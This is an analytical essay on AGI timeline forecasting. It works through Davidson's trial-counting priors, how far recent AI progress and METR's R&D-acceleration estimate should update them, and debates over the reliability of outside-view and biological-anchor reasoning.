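Aggressive rules lose weight because the failures were unlikely under them. The failures were 58 times as probable under the 1/300 rule as under Laplace's. More moderate rules lose less weight. In 2021, Davidson put equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. Updating on the failures lowered his probability of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4% and left only 7% of the weight on 1/10. Without the 1/10 rule, updating lowered the probability only from 5.2% to 4.4%.

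A late start-time helps an aggressive rule keep its weight, because fewer failures count against it. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 is 59% if you count from 1956, but 79% if you count from 2000. The version that starts in 2000 therefore keeps almost as much weight as the 1/300 rule, and it gives a 7.4% chance of AGI by 2036. Laplace's rule would still lose most of its weight with a 2000 start, because it gave only a 1/27 chance of no AGI since then.

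The starting weights should not reflect the failures, because the update will count them anyway. The start-time should not reflect them either. A legitimate reason to start late is one that someone could have given in 1956, such as that AGI would be out of reach until computers were about as powerful as brains. Starting in 2000 only because the earlier attempts failed would discard the evidence against the rule.

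### How likely is it that AGI never arrives?

All of Davidson's rules imply that AGI will arrive eventually if research inputs keep growing, unless we give some weight to AGI being impossible. The table below starts with a 20% weight on impossibility and 80% on a rule that counts years from 1956.

| First-trial probability | AGI impossible, after 64 failures | AGI by 2036, from 2021 | AGI impossible, after 70 failures | AGI by 2036, from 2027 |
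|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 24% | 2.0% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 30% | 3.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 38% | 4.8% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 54% | 4.7% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 69% | 3.5% |

Raising the first-trial probability raises the forecast up to a point, then lowers it, because past failures become stronger evidence that AGI is impossible, as they did with Laplace's rule. With these starting weights, no first-trial probability gives more than about a 5% chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036.

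Davidson finds such large shifts towards impossibility implausible. He treats this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100. He is therefore choosing an input partly by judging its consequences, which is a normal way to check a set of beliefs but adds no new data.

His central case starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible. He raised the figure to allow for the view that AGI has so many independent requirements that a century of work would have almost no chance of meeting them all. For a forecast to 2036, that view has nearly the same effect as impossibility. Without this allowance, 10% may seem high, because human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible.

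### What drives the 8%

The table below shows how Davidson divides the starting weight on compute among three rules. Its last two columns show the calculation for his central case, using the failures to the end of 2020.

| Rule | Low case | Central case | High case | Central weight after 2020 | Contribution to central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% | 33% | 1.4 points |
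| Researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% | 26% | 2.1 points |
| Compute, exchange rate of 5 | 0% | 5% | 10% | 4% | 0.4 points |
| Compute, even chance by 10²⁴ FLOP | 0% | 10% | 10% | 7% | 0.7 points |
| Compute, even chance by 10⁴¹ FLOP | 0% | 15% | 20% | 18% | 2.9 points |
| AGI impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% | 13% | 0 points |

The contributions add up to 7.4% before rounding, close to the 7.5% that Davidson reports and rounds to 8%. In his low case, updating hardly changes the weights, because the rules based on years and researchers gave the failures probabilities of 94% and 90%, respectively. In his high case, the same two rules lose less weight because they count failures only from 2000.

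The compute rule based on evolution contributes the most to the central forecast, though it started with only 15% of the weight. It has a late start-time and gives a 16% chance of AGI by 2036. Without it, the central forecast would be 5.5%, so anyone who doubts that we can estimate from biology how much compute AGI needs should use a noticeably lower number.

Three of the rules (the years rule, the researchers rule, and the compute rule with an exchange rate of 5) also depend on the same judgement that AGI had a 1/300 chance in an ordinary first year. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. Together they start with 65% of the weight. Changing the judgement to 1/1000 in all three lowers the central forecast to 4.8%, and changing it to 1/100 raises it to 10%.

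Averaging reference classes that overlap gives their shared evidence too much weight. For example, steam power and electrification are on Davidson's list of successful technologies, and they were also part of the economic transformations behind his 1/130 ceiling. Suppose two nearly identical classes each give a 1% chance of AGI and a different class gives 10%. Weighting all three equally produces 4%, but treating the similar pair as one class produces 5.5%. It is better to divide the weight between distinct kinds of evidence first, and then among the classes within each kind. Using reference classes as constraints avoids this problem, because applying the same ceiling twice doesn't lower it.

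A wide mixture represents uncertainty fairly when a forecaster has examined the rules and still can't say which is best. If the result depends on one rule that the forecaster included without much thought, the mixture hides that choice. The forecaster can easily check for this by removing each rule in turn. The forecaster should also publish the separate results, because an 8% forecast could come from several rules that agree or from an even split between 0% and 16%. If the rules are split, research into which one is right could change the forecast a great deal.

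## How far should recent AI progress move the prior?

Davidson's prior leaves out everything people know about what AI systems can do. Bayes' rule is the standard way to add that knowledge, and the arithmetic is easiest with odds. An 8% chance is odds of 8 to 92, or 1 to 11.5. To update, you multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI arrives by the end of 2036 than if it doesn't:

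new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If today's AI systems are ten times as likely in the first case as in the second, the odds become 10 to 11.5, or a 47% chance.

| Prior for AGI by the end of 2036 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 20 | Ratio needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (Davidson's central forecast, from 2021) | 30% | 47% | 63% | 11.5 |
| 7% (years, researchers and compute, from 2027) | 27% | 43% | 60% | 13 |
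| 3.8% (years and researchers, from 2027) | 16% | 28% | 44% | 25 |
| 2.6% (years only, from 2027) | 12% | 21% | 35% | 37 |

The lower three rows use the trial counts recalculated to the end of 2026. Two people who both give the evidence a ratio of 10 can still end up at 21% and 43% because they counted past effort differently.

### How surprising are today's systems?

The ratio depends on how likely systems like today's were to exist by 2026 if AGI is ten years away, compared with how likely they were if it is a century away. Nobody can look up these likelihoods, so the ones below are invented to show which judgement matters most. The priors come from Davidson's 2021 forecast, which gave AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100.

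| AGI arrives | Prior | Chance of today's systems, first forecaster | Posterior | Chance of today's systems, second forecaster | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 8% | 40% | 44% | 40% | 27% |
| 2037 to 2100 | 12% | 20% | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| Later or never | 80% | 2% | 22% | 8% | 53% |

The two forecasters disagree only about how often technology gets this far when AGI is still very distant. The first thinks it happens one time in 50, so their forecast for 2036 is 44%, while the second thinks it happens one time in 12, so theirs is 27%.

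The first forecaster thinks today's systems are 20 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as they are if it arrives after 2100 or never. But the likelihood ratio between "by 2036" and "not by 2036" is only about 9, because "not by 2036" also includes arrival between 2037 and 2100, and today's systems would be unsurprising if AGI were due in 2050. Someone who uses the ratio of 20 to update the probability of AGI by 2036 will therefore update too far.

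Forecasts recorded in advance help somewhat in estimating these likelihoods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results are evidence against hypotheses that predicted slow progress by now. They are weaker evidence against the view that AI will keep improving quickly at many tasks but fall short at others for decades, because that view also predicts 18 months of fast progress.

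### Visible distance from AGI

In an appendix, Davidson lists four kinds of evidence that could move someone away from his prior, but he gives no likelihood ratios for any of them.

In 2021 AI systems were far from human performance at running a company, writing a novel, conducting scientific research or being a good parent. This gap lowers the forecast probability of AGI in the near term. How much it should fall depends on the size of the gap, how fast systems are closing it, how steady that pace is, and how sure the forecaster is about all three.

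The same adjustment is smaller now if it covers fewer years. If the 7% for 2027 to 2036 is spread evenly and you can rule out 2027 and 2028, about 5.7% is left for the other eight years. The adjustment is also harder to justify because AI systems now do part of scientific research, which was one of Davidson's examples of a distant ability. Novels have held up better as an example. In *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November 2026, thezvi still calls AI systems remarkably bad at writing.

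Davidson's other three kinds of evidence are surveys of AI researchers, Ajeya Cotra's compute-based forecast, and economic history. The surveys and Cotra's forecast both gave higher probabilities than his, though Cotra's were only slightly higher. He thought economic history could raise or lower the probability. The more you trust such arguments, he says, the less you should rely on his prior.

A forecaster can lower the probability of AGI in the next two years because systems still lack important abilities, and also raise it for the early 2030s because they are gaining abilities quickly.

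### Task lengths and the capability index

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of that speed. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each system's successes and failures and reads off the task length at which the system succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 80% horizon is always much shorter than the 50% horizon.

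Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. METR puts the same model's 50% horizon at at least 16 hours, but warns that its tasks can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours, even after it increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 in January. So the measure is least reliable for the newest systems, which forecasters most want to know about.

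In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) revised their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. At four months, the 80% horizon would go from four hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours in nine doublings, or by early 2029. Under the Lindy default, counting from 2019, the trend has a 70% chance of lasting that long. But a system that can do a year of well-defined programming isn't AGI in Davidson's sense, and the extrapolation doesn't show how much longer AGI would take.

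The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the leading score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. In September Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167.

These two measures are largely the same evidence. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, fifteen points a year is three doublings a year, or one every four months, which matches the trend on METR's tasks. Multiplying a ratio for the index by another for the horizon would therefore count much of the same progress twice.

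Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress is speeding up. It repeatedly fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the time horizon, and a combined score for mathematics. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

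The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a system five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training for these conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and so to train on. Their acceleration is good evidence that AI will soon be very strong in those fields, but weaker evidence about the whole range of work in Davidson's definition.

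The study also did not identify a single growth rate, because several curves predicted about equally well. The choice of curve hardly matters over six months, but over ten years a straight line and a curve that rises to infinity give very different forecasts.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI systems now make AI research faster, extrapolating from past trends will underestimate future progress. Developers have reported such speedups for some time. Anthropic says its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. According to *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist, OpenAI rated Astra 6.2, released in November, "High" for its capacity to improve AI.

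METR published an outside estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't surprise them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

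The estimate has several weaknesses. It relies on Anthropic's version of the capability index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself says that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier growth it used for comparison may have been unusually slow. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the acceleration appears mainly in unreleased models.

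Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing it would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

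METR's report should move a forecaster a good deal, but by less than if its measurement were certain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take the report to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Suppose the 4% was sound, and that METR's method would produce such a finding 80% of the time if the speed-up was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The chance that the speed-up is real then rises from 4% to 25%, so a false reading is still more likely. If the 4% was badly wrong, as Lifland and colleagues now believe, the chance is much higher.

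### Reasons for a smaller update

Naam thinks the benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI and Google have both published success rates for the work their own staff give to AI. From these, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The capability index implies horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

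Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and an expert in that area may be up to ten times as fast. A constant gap also delays the forecast less than its size suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the task length at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, but four months at one company is too short a record to be sure.

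Effects on final output also look weaker than effects on individual tasks. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR estimates that it roughly doubled the company's overall rate of progress. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. METR (2026), a review of Anthropic's February risk report, had also criticised the sample size and question wording of an earlier staff survey. A METR study of programmers found a gain of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

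Even the company-wide acceleration may not be mostly due to AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Their analysis weakens METR's 80% figure but doesn't provide a replacement, because it leaves open how much AI contributed.

AI systems are also unreliable in ways that matter for Davidson's definition. In a July 2026 podcast interview, Toby Ord told Wiblin that he expects a leading model to make at least one blatant error per hour of conversation, plus others that a non-specialist would miss. In April, Demis Hassabis listed memory, consistent reasoning and learning from new experience as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Even so, he has since moved his AGI forecast closer.

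Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* disputes the common inference that AGI must be far off if such gaps mean it needs a new paradigm. It lists the main discoveries behind today's language models, including modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and long chains of reasoning in 2024. Those four came in the 16 years to 2026. If discoveries keep arriving at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next ten years is 92%, and the chance of at least three is 46%. These four are a small reference class chosen in hindsight, and the missing discovery could be harder. But the need for a new idea doesn't by itself justify a low forecast for 2036.

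Earlier waves of optimism are another reason for caution. Simon and Newell's 1958 prediction of a computer-proved theorem within ten years was wrong by decades, and champion-level chess turned out not to need general intelligence. Excitement has often appeared without AGI following, so excitement alone should get a likelihood ratio close to 1. Measured performance should get a higher ratio, particularly after 18 months in which most forecasters underestimated it.

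### Counting compute twice

Today's AI systems are good partly because developers trained them with far more compute than earlier systems, and Davidson's compute-based rules already include that growth. A forecaster who starts from those rules and then updates on how good the systems have become may count that growth twice.

The table at the start of the section shows how much counting compute twice can matter. Counting only years and researchers gives 3.8% for 2027 to 2036, and adding the compute rules raises it to 7%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. If you think everything known about AI progress, including the growth in compute, justifies a ratio of 10, applying it to 3.8% gives 28%. Applying the same ratio to 7% gives 43%, and the extra 15 points come from using the compute twice. Starting from 7% also gives 28% if you first divide the ratio by 1.9, which leaves 5.2.

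A forecaster who keeps compute in the prior should update only on progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. Better algorithms count, and so does the acceleration at Anthropic if METR is right that compute didn't cause it. If Imas and Garicano are right that inputs explain much of the acceleration, less of it counts.

The researcher-based prior has the opposite problem. Davidson notes that fast growth in the number of researchers is a sign that earlier research went well, because success attracts people and money. His rules count the new researchers only as more trials, not as a sign of progress, so a forecaster could reasonably raise the prior a little.

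Other people's forecasts also draw on the same evidence. In November, several forecasters moved their AGI dates closer, mainly because of METR's report. If you have already updated on the report, you mostly learn from their new dates how they interpreted it.

### Three current forecasts

In July, four months before METR's report, Ord's median for the arrival of transformative AI was 2038. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that have at least doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress. This is more demanding than Davidson's definition of AGI, which doesn't require the system to have had any effect yet. Ord told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out transformative AI arriving in nine months, and that the middle or late 2030s or beyond was quite plausible. He thinks even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant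 graduate, who still needs between six months and 20 years of experience to do senior jobs well.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts between 20 April and 11 May. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee 2026) gives the survey's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and the reported median of 2050 applies only to those cases. This implies a chance of roughly 40% (half of 80%) that AGI arrives by 2050, so the panel's overall median is later than 2050. The late date is more striking because this target is easier than Davidson's, since it lets AI cost more than a person and miss some tasks. The survey came before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report.

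The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a threshold at least as demanding as Davidson's AGI. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that such AI would arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They extrapolate several trends, such as how much AI speeds up programmers, and the results can be sensitive to the starting estimate. In an example from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo assumed that AI multiplied programmers' productivity by 2, that the gain (the multiplier minus 1) doubled every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers once the multiplier reached 20. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the starting multiplier were 1.04, his rough lower bound, it would take 44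 months.

The last column below works backwards from each forecast to the ratio that would produce it from the trial-counting prior, with compute included.

| Forecaster | What must exist | Forecast | Prior for the same date | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI able to take over the world and double the speed of science | 50% by 2038 | About 8% | About 11 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI better than a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work | About 40% by 2050 | About 11% | About 5 |
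| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | About 0.7% | About 75 to 260 |

The definitions differ, so the ratios are only a rough comparison. The prior still visibly influences a forecast like the panel's, which moderate evidence is enough to justify, but it has almost no influence on the AI Futures forecast. Justifying that forecast takes evidence at least 75 times as probable if AGI is about a year away as it would be otherwise. METR's report isn't enough on its own, because its finding would also be fairly likely if AGI were five or ten years away, just as today's systems would be unsurprising if AGI were due in 2050.

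In August the AI Futures Project still allowed for some outside-view caution. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. Eli Lifland also pushed his dates later to allow for unknown problems. He said a similar earlier adjustment, from the model's 2028 to 2030, had turned out to look right. Three months later he expected a more advanced milestone, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027. Such a large change may be the correct response to new data, but it also suggests that nothing in the method limited how far the forecast could move.

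Other readers of the same report changed their forecasts less. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives that milestone somewhat less than a 50% chance in 2027 and says people should have made many of the recent updates months ago.

The end of 2027 will be only a weak test of these views. Suppose you are equally confident in a forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then and another who gives it 5%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then and nobody has deliberately slowed development, your confidence in the second forecaster should rise from 50% to 66%.

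## When can outside-view reasoning about AGI be trusted?

The outside view is well regarded because it worked in construction budgeting and forecasting tournaments. People who apply it to AGI often cite that record, so it matters how closely AGI resembles those cases.

### Railways, roads and tunnels

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, and his colleagues compared the final costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with their budgets when the decision to build was made. Nine in ten went over budget. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) puts the average overrun at 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over the 70 years of data. The Channel Tunnel's owner told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but construction went 80% over budget.

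In reference-class forecasting, a planner corrects such a budget by deciding where the new project belongs in the range of past overruns. A railway budgeted at £1 billion would start from an estimate of about £1.45 billion. Flyvbjerg et al. report that the rail average comes from 58 projects with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. The average is probably right to within about ten points, but a single railway's overrun can easily differ from it by 38 points.

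These figures show that planners underestimate costs, but not that reference-class forecasting helps. The best evidence that it does comes from Britain, which made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) studied 107 major projects and found that the average British overrun fell from 38% to 5%. British projects also beat their target rate for finishing within budget by 12%, while American projects, whose planners had mostly not adopted the method, missed theirs by 17%.

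This wasn't a controlled experiment. The 38% comes from an older Treasury review, because the government no longer held records of the earlier projects. Builders may also spend more when they have bigger budgets. Even so, a fall from 38% to 5% is large, and it came from real forecasts made before anyone knew the outcome.

Researchers still disagree about why projects overrun. In Forster (2018), *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, a critic, Love, complains that Flyvbjerg has "fooled many people" into blaming delusion or deception. A planner can correct a budget without settling this disagreement, as long as the causes of past overruns still apply.

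### Forecasting tournaments

The other main evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament with nearly 500 questions about world affairs. Tetlock's team recruited thousands of volunteers, who made more than a million forecasts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner report that the team beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. About an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%. We can't attribute all of that improvement to reference classes, because the training taught other techniques besides looking for comparable cases.

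Most of the questions closed within a year. In Tetlock's earlier research, expert accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead, and he knows of no evidence that anyone can forecast more than the obvious about politics or economics ten years ahead.

| | Railway budgets | Tournament questions | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | 58 finished railways | Often many, such as earlier elections | None finished, so forecasters use other technologies or goals |
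| Outcome | Final cost | A judge rules on a fixed date | People already dispute whether it has happened |
| Feedback | After each project | Usually within a year | Once, possibly decades away |
| Conditions | Overruns steady for 70 years | Mostly stable over a few months | Effort, compute and AI's own role in research are changing fast |

AGI does badly in every row. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association recommended reference-class forecasting for "non-routine projects". But a city's first tram line is non-routine only for that city, because other cities have built trams.

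No reference class that forecasters have used for AGI so far combines good data with a close resemblance to AGI. Mathematical conjectures come closest to the railway standard, but Davidson thinks they are the least informative about AGI. The class he considers most relevant rests on 11 successes picked in hindsight.

### Borrowed credit

Daniel Kokotajlo begins *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) with someone's claim that we must use the outside view to understand AGI's arrival because nobody has ever seen it happen. He thinks this is exactly backwards, since the outside view would work much better if we had seen AGI arrive many times.

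He then lists what people call an outside view. The list includes reference-class forecasting, but also extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or crowds, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class at all. The evidence from studies like Flyvbjerg's and Tetlock's supports a narrower practice, so in his view the other methods borrow credit that they haven't earned. His remedy is to stop using the term and name the method instead. (He mentions Davidson's four reference classes as a case where someone who said "outside view" did have data behind it.)

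One reviewer called Kokotajlo's proposed ban on the term "outside view" far too absolute, noting that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism" and nobody proposes to drop those words. The reviewer would rather ask people what they mean when they say "outside view". Kokotajlo agreed that this milder advice was sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept using both "outside view" and "inside view" because they mark a real difference, with people looking for patterns when they take the outside view and for mechanisms when they take the inside view. Yudkowsky worried that the ban would fail because people would relabel every analogy as reference-class forecasting.

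A reader who defended the term gave an example of its value. Some forecasters argued that AI had recently matched insects just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computers. But Moravec had compared AI to insects in the 1980s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had reached roughly insect level in the 1970s. If experts have had this impression several times over decades, a new report of it deserves suspicion. (Bostrom may have been joking, as someone else pointed out.)

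Kokotajlo is right that calling a method an "outside view" can give it credibility that other methods earned, and his advice to name the specific method is easy to follow for AGI. Laplace's rule is a prior, Roodman's growth model is a trend extrapolation, and Davidson's 8% is an average across several rules. Park's results don't directly support any of them, which doesn't make them wrong but does mean that each must be justified separately.

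### Does the outside view end the argument?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objects less to the term "outside view" than to how people use it in debate. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* he accepts that the method works for everyday plans. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with similar work in the past.

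To predict when a student will finish the next essay, you can ask when they finished the last one and ignore any reasons why this time will be different. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after many earlier draws. But a commenter used similar reasoning to dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion, grouping it with beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. Robin Hanson extrapolated his growth phases and warned readers to expect excuses for why the next one would be an exception. Yudkowsky argues that the experiments on shoppers and students don't justify ignoring arguments about an intelligence explosion, because the cases being compared don't come from one barrel.

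Hanson replied that he had discussed Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never tried to end the conversation. He sees a continuum from surface features of known value to long chains of reasoning about hidden mechanisms, and he thinks Yudkowsky's chains rest on untested concepts. Another commenter added that you can expect an argument to be weak and still be willing to hear it.

Hanson's worry about long chains is sound. If a forecast needs five independent steps to go as expected and each has an 80% chance, it has only a 33% chance of being right. Detailed stories about AI also have a poor record. In 1999, Yudkowsky, then a teenager, called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself to transcendence, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015.

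But an untested mechanism doesn't make a loose analogy any better. Yudkowsky suggests removing the labels, listing the past events, and asking how much evidence they give about the new one. By that test, two earlier jumps in economic growth give very little evidence about the year AGI will arrive.

### The trick that never works

Yudkowsky separately attacks biology-based AGI dates in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, and he expected human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. They reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

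Yudkowsky says that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. He adds that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would date AGI to the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to help, and he thinks the same is true of computation.

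Yudkowsky next criticized Cotra's report on biological anchors, which dated AGI by working out when developers could afford the compute suggested by her biological estimates. The report assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years. At that rate, algorithms became about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers should have been able to match any 2021 AI system using 2006 methods and 50 times the compute. Yudkowsky thinks this is plainly false, because in 2006 nobody knew how to turn that much extra compute into better results.

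He also claimed that Cotra's dates were too late, which seems inconsistent with calling her method uninformative. An imaginary opponent raises this objection in his essay's dialogue, and he concedes that there is "some justice" in it. He then separates the two claims, saying that the method provides very little information and that he expects AGI sooner for other reasons.

This criticism applies to part of Davidson's prior. Dropping the two biology-based compute rules from his central case and rescaling the remaining weights lowers the 2021 forecast from about 8% to about 5%.

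### What happened to the biological anchors

Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Scott Alexander revisited the report in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. He thinks its general approach held up well, since AI did improve mainly through more compute, but he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible.

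He traces the error mostly to the growth rate of effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra's model and a later one by Davidson predicted growth of about 3.6-fold a year. Using data from Epoch AI, John Crox found that it had been 10.7-fold. Spending and chip prices were close to the forecast, but algorithms had become three times as efficient each year instead of 1.3 times.

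Alexander estimates that in 2020 AGI was about 12 orders of magnitude away, or a trillion-fold increase. Dividing that distance by the orders of magnitude gained each year gives the number of years from 2020 to AGI, so the forecast depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Growth in effective compute | Per year | Years to grow a trillion-fold | Date, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
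| Correcting only algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| As measured | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

(Cotra's own model had more parts, which is why its median was 2052. Crox put the new figures into Davidson's later model and got 2030.)

Cotra based her estimate mainly on progress on ImageNet and then lowered it. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks, where more improvements were still available. Her model therefore had a reference-class problem, because she used the record of an easy task to forecast a hard one. She had warned readers that she had researched this input the least. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later pointed out that using single values instead of ranges for such inputs made the model overconfident.

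Davidson took his exchange rate between compute and research from the same ImageNet result. If algorithms really improve threefold a year, one doubling of research is worth about 11 doublings of compute instead of 5. Compute then counts for less, and the forecast from that rule falls from about 10% to about 6%. The correction that brings Cotra's date closer therefore pushes this part of Davidson's forecast further away. (It hardly changes his total, because the rule had only 5% of the weight.)

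Yudkowsky's record in the review is mixed. He had expected a new paradigm to make the calculation obsolete, and Alexander sees none so far. But he had also argued that AGI would come before the 2050s if either current methods worked sooner than expected or someone found better ones, and Alexander thinks the first is happening. Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, had warned that the elaborate model really depended on one or two parameters. He mainly meant the falling price of computing but also mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms.

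This test case is limited evidence because AGI hasn't arrived. Alexander can only compare Cotra's date with what forecasters now expect. Her prediction of the growth rate failed, but her estimate of how much compute AGI needs hasn't been tested yet. If AGI arrives in 2052, her median will have been exactly right.

### Can anyone test these priors?

Davidson's calendar-year prior is even harder to test. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it implied a 6/369, or 1.6%, chance that AGI would arrive between 2021 and 2026. The probability that AGI would not arrive was therefore 98.4% under this prior, compared with 90% under a prior that put the chance of arrival at 10%. The fact that AGI did not arrive favours Davidson's prior by only 1.09 to 1. Even against a prior that put the chance of arrival at 50%, the ratio is just under 2 to 1.

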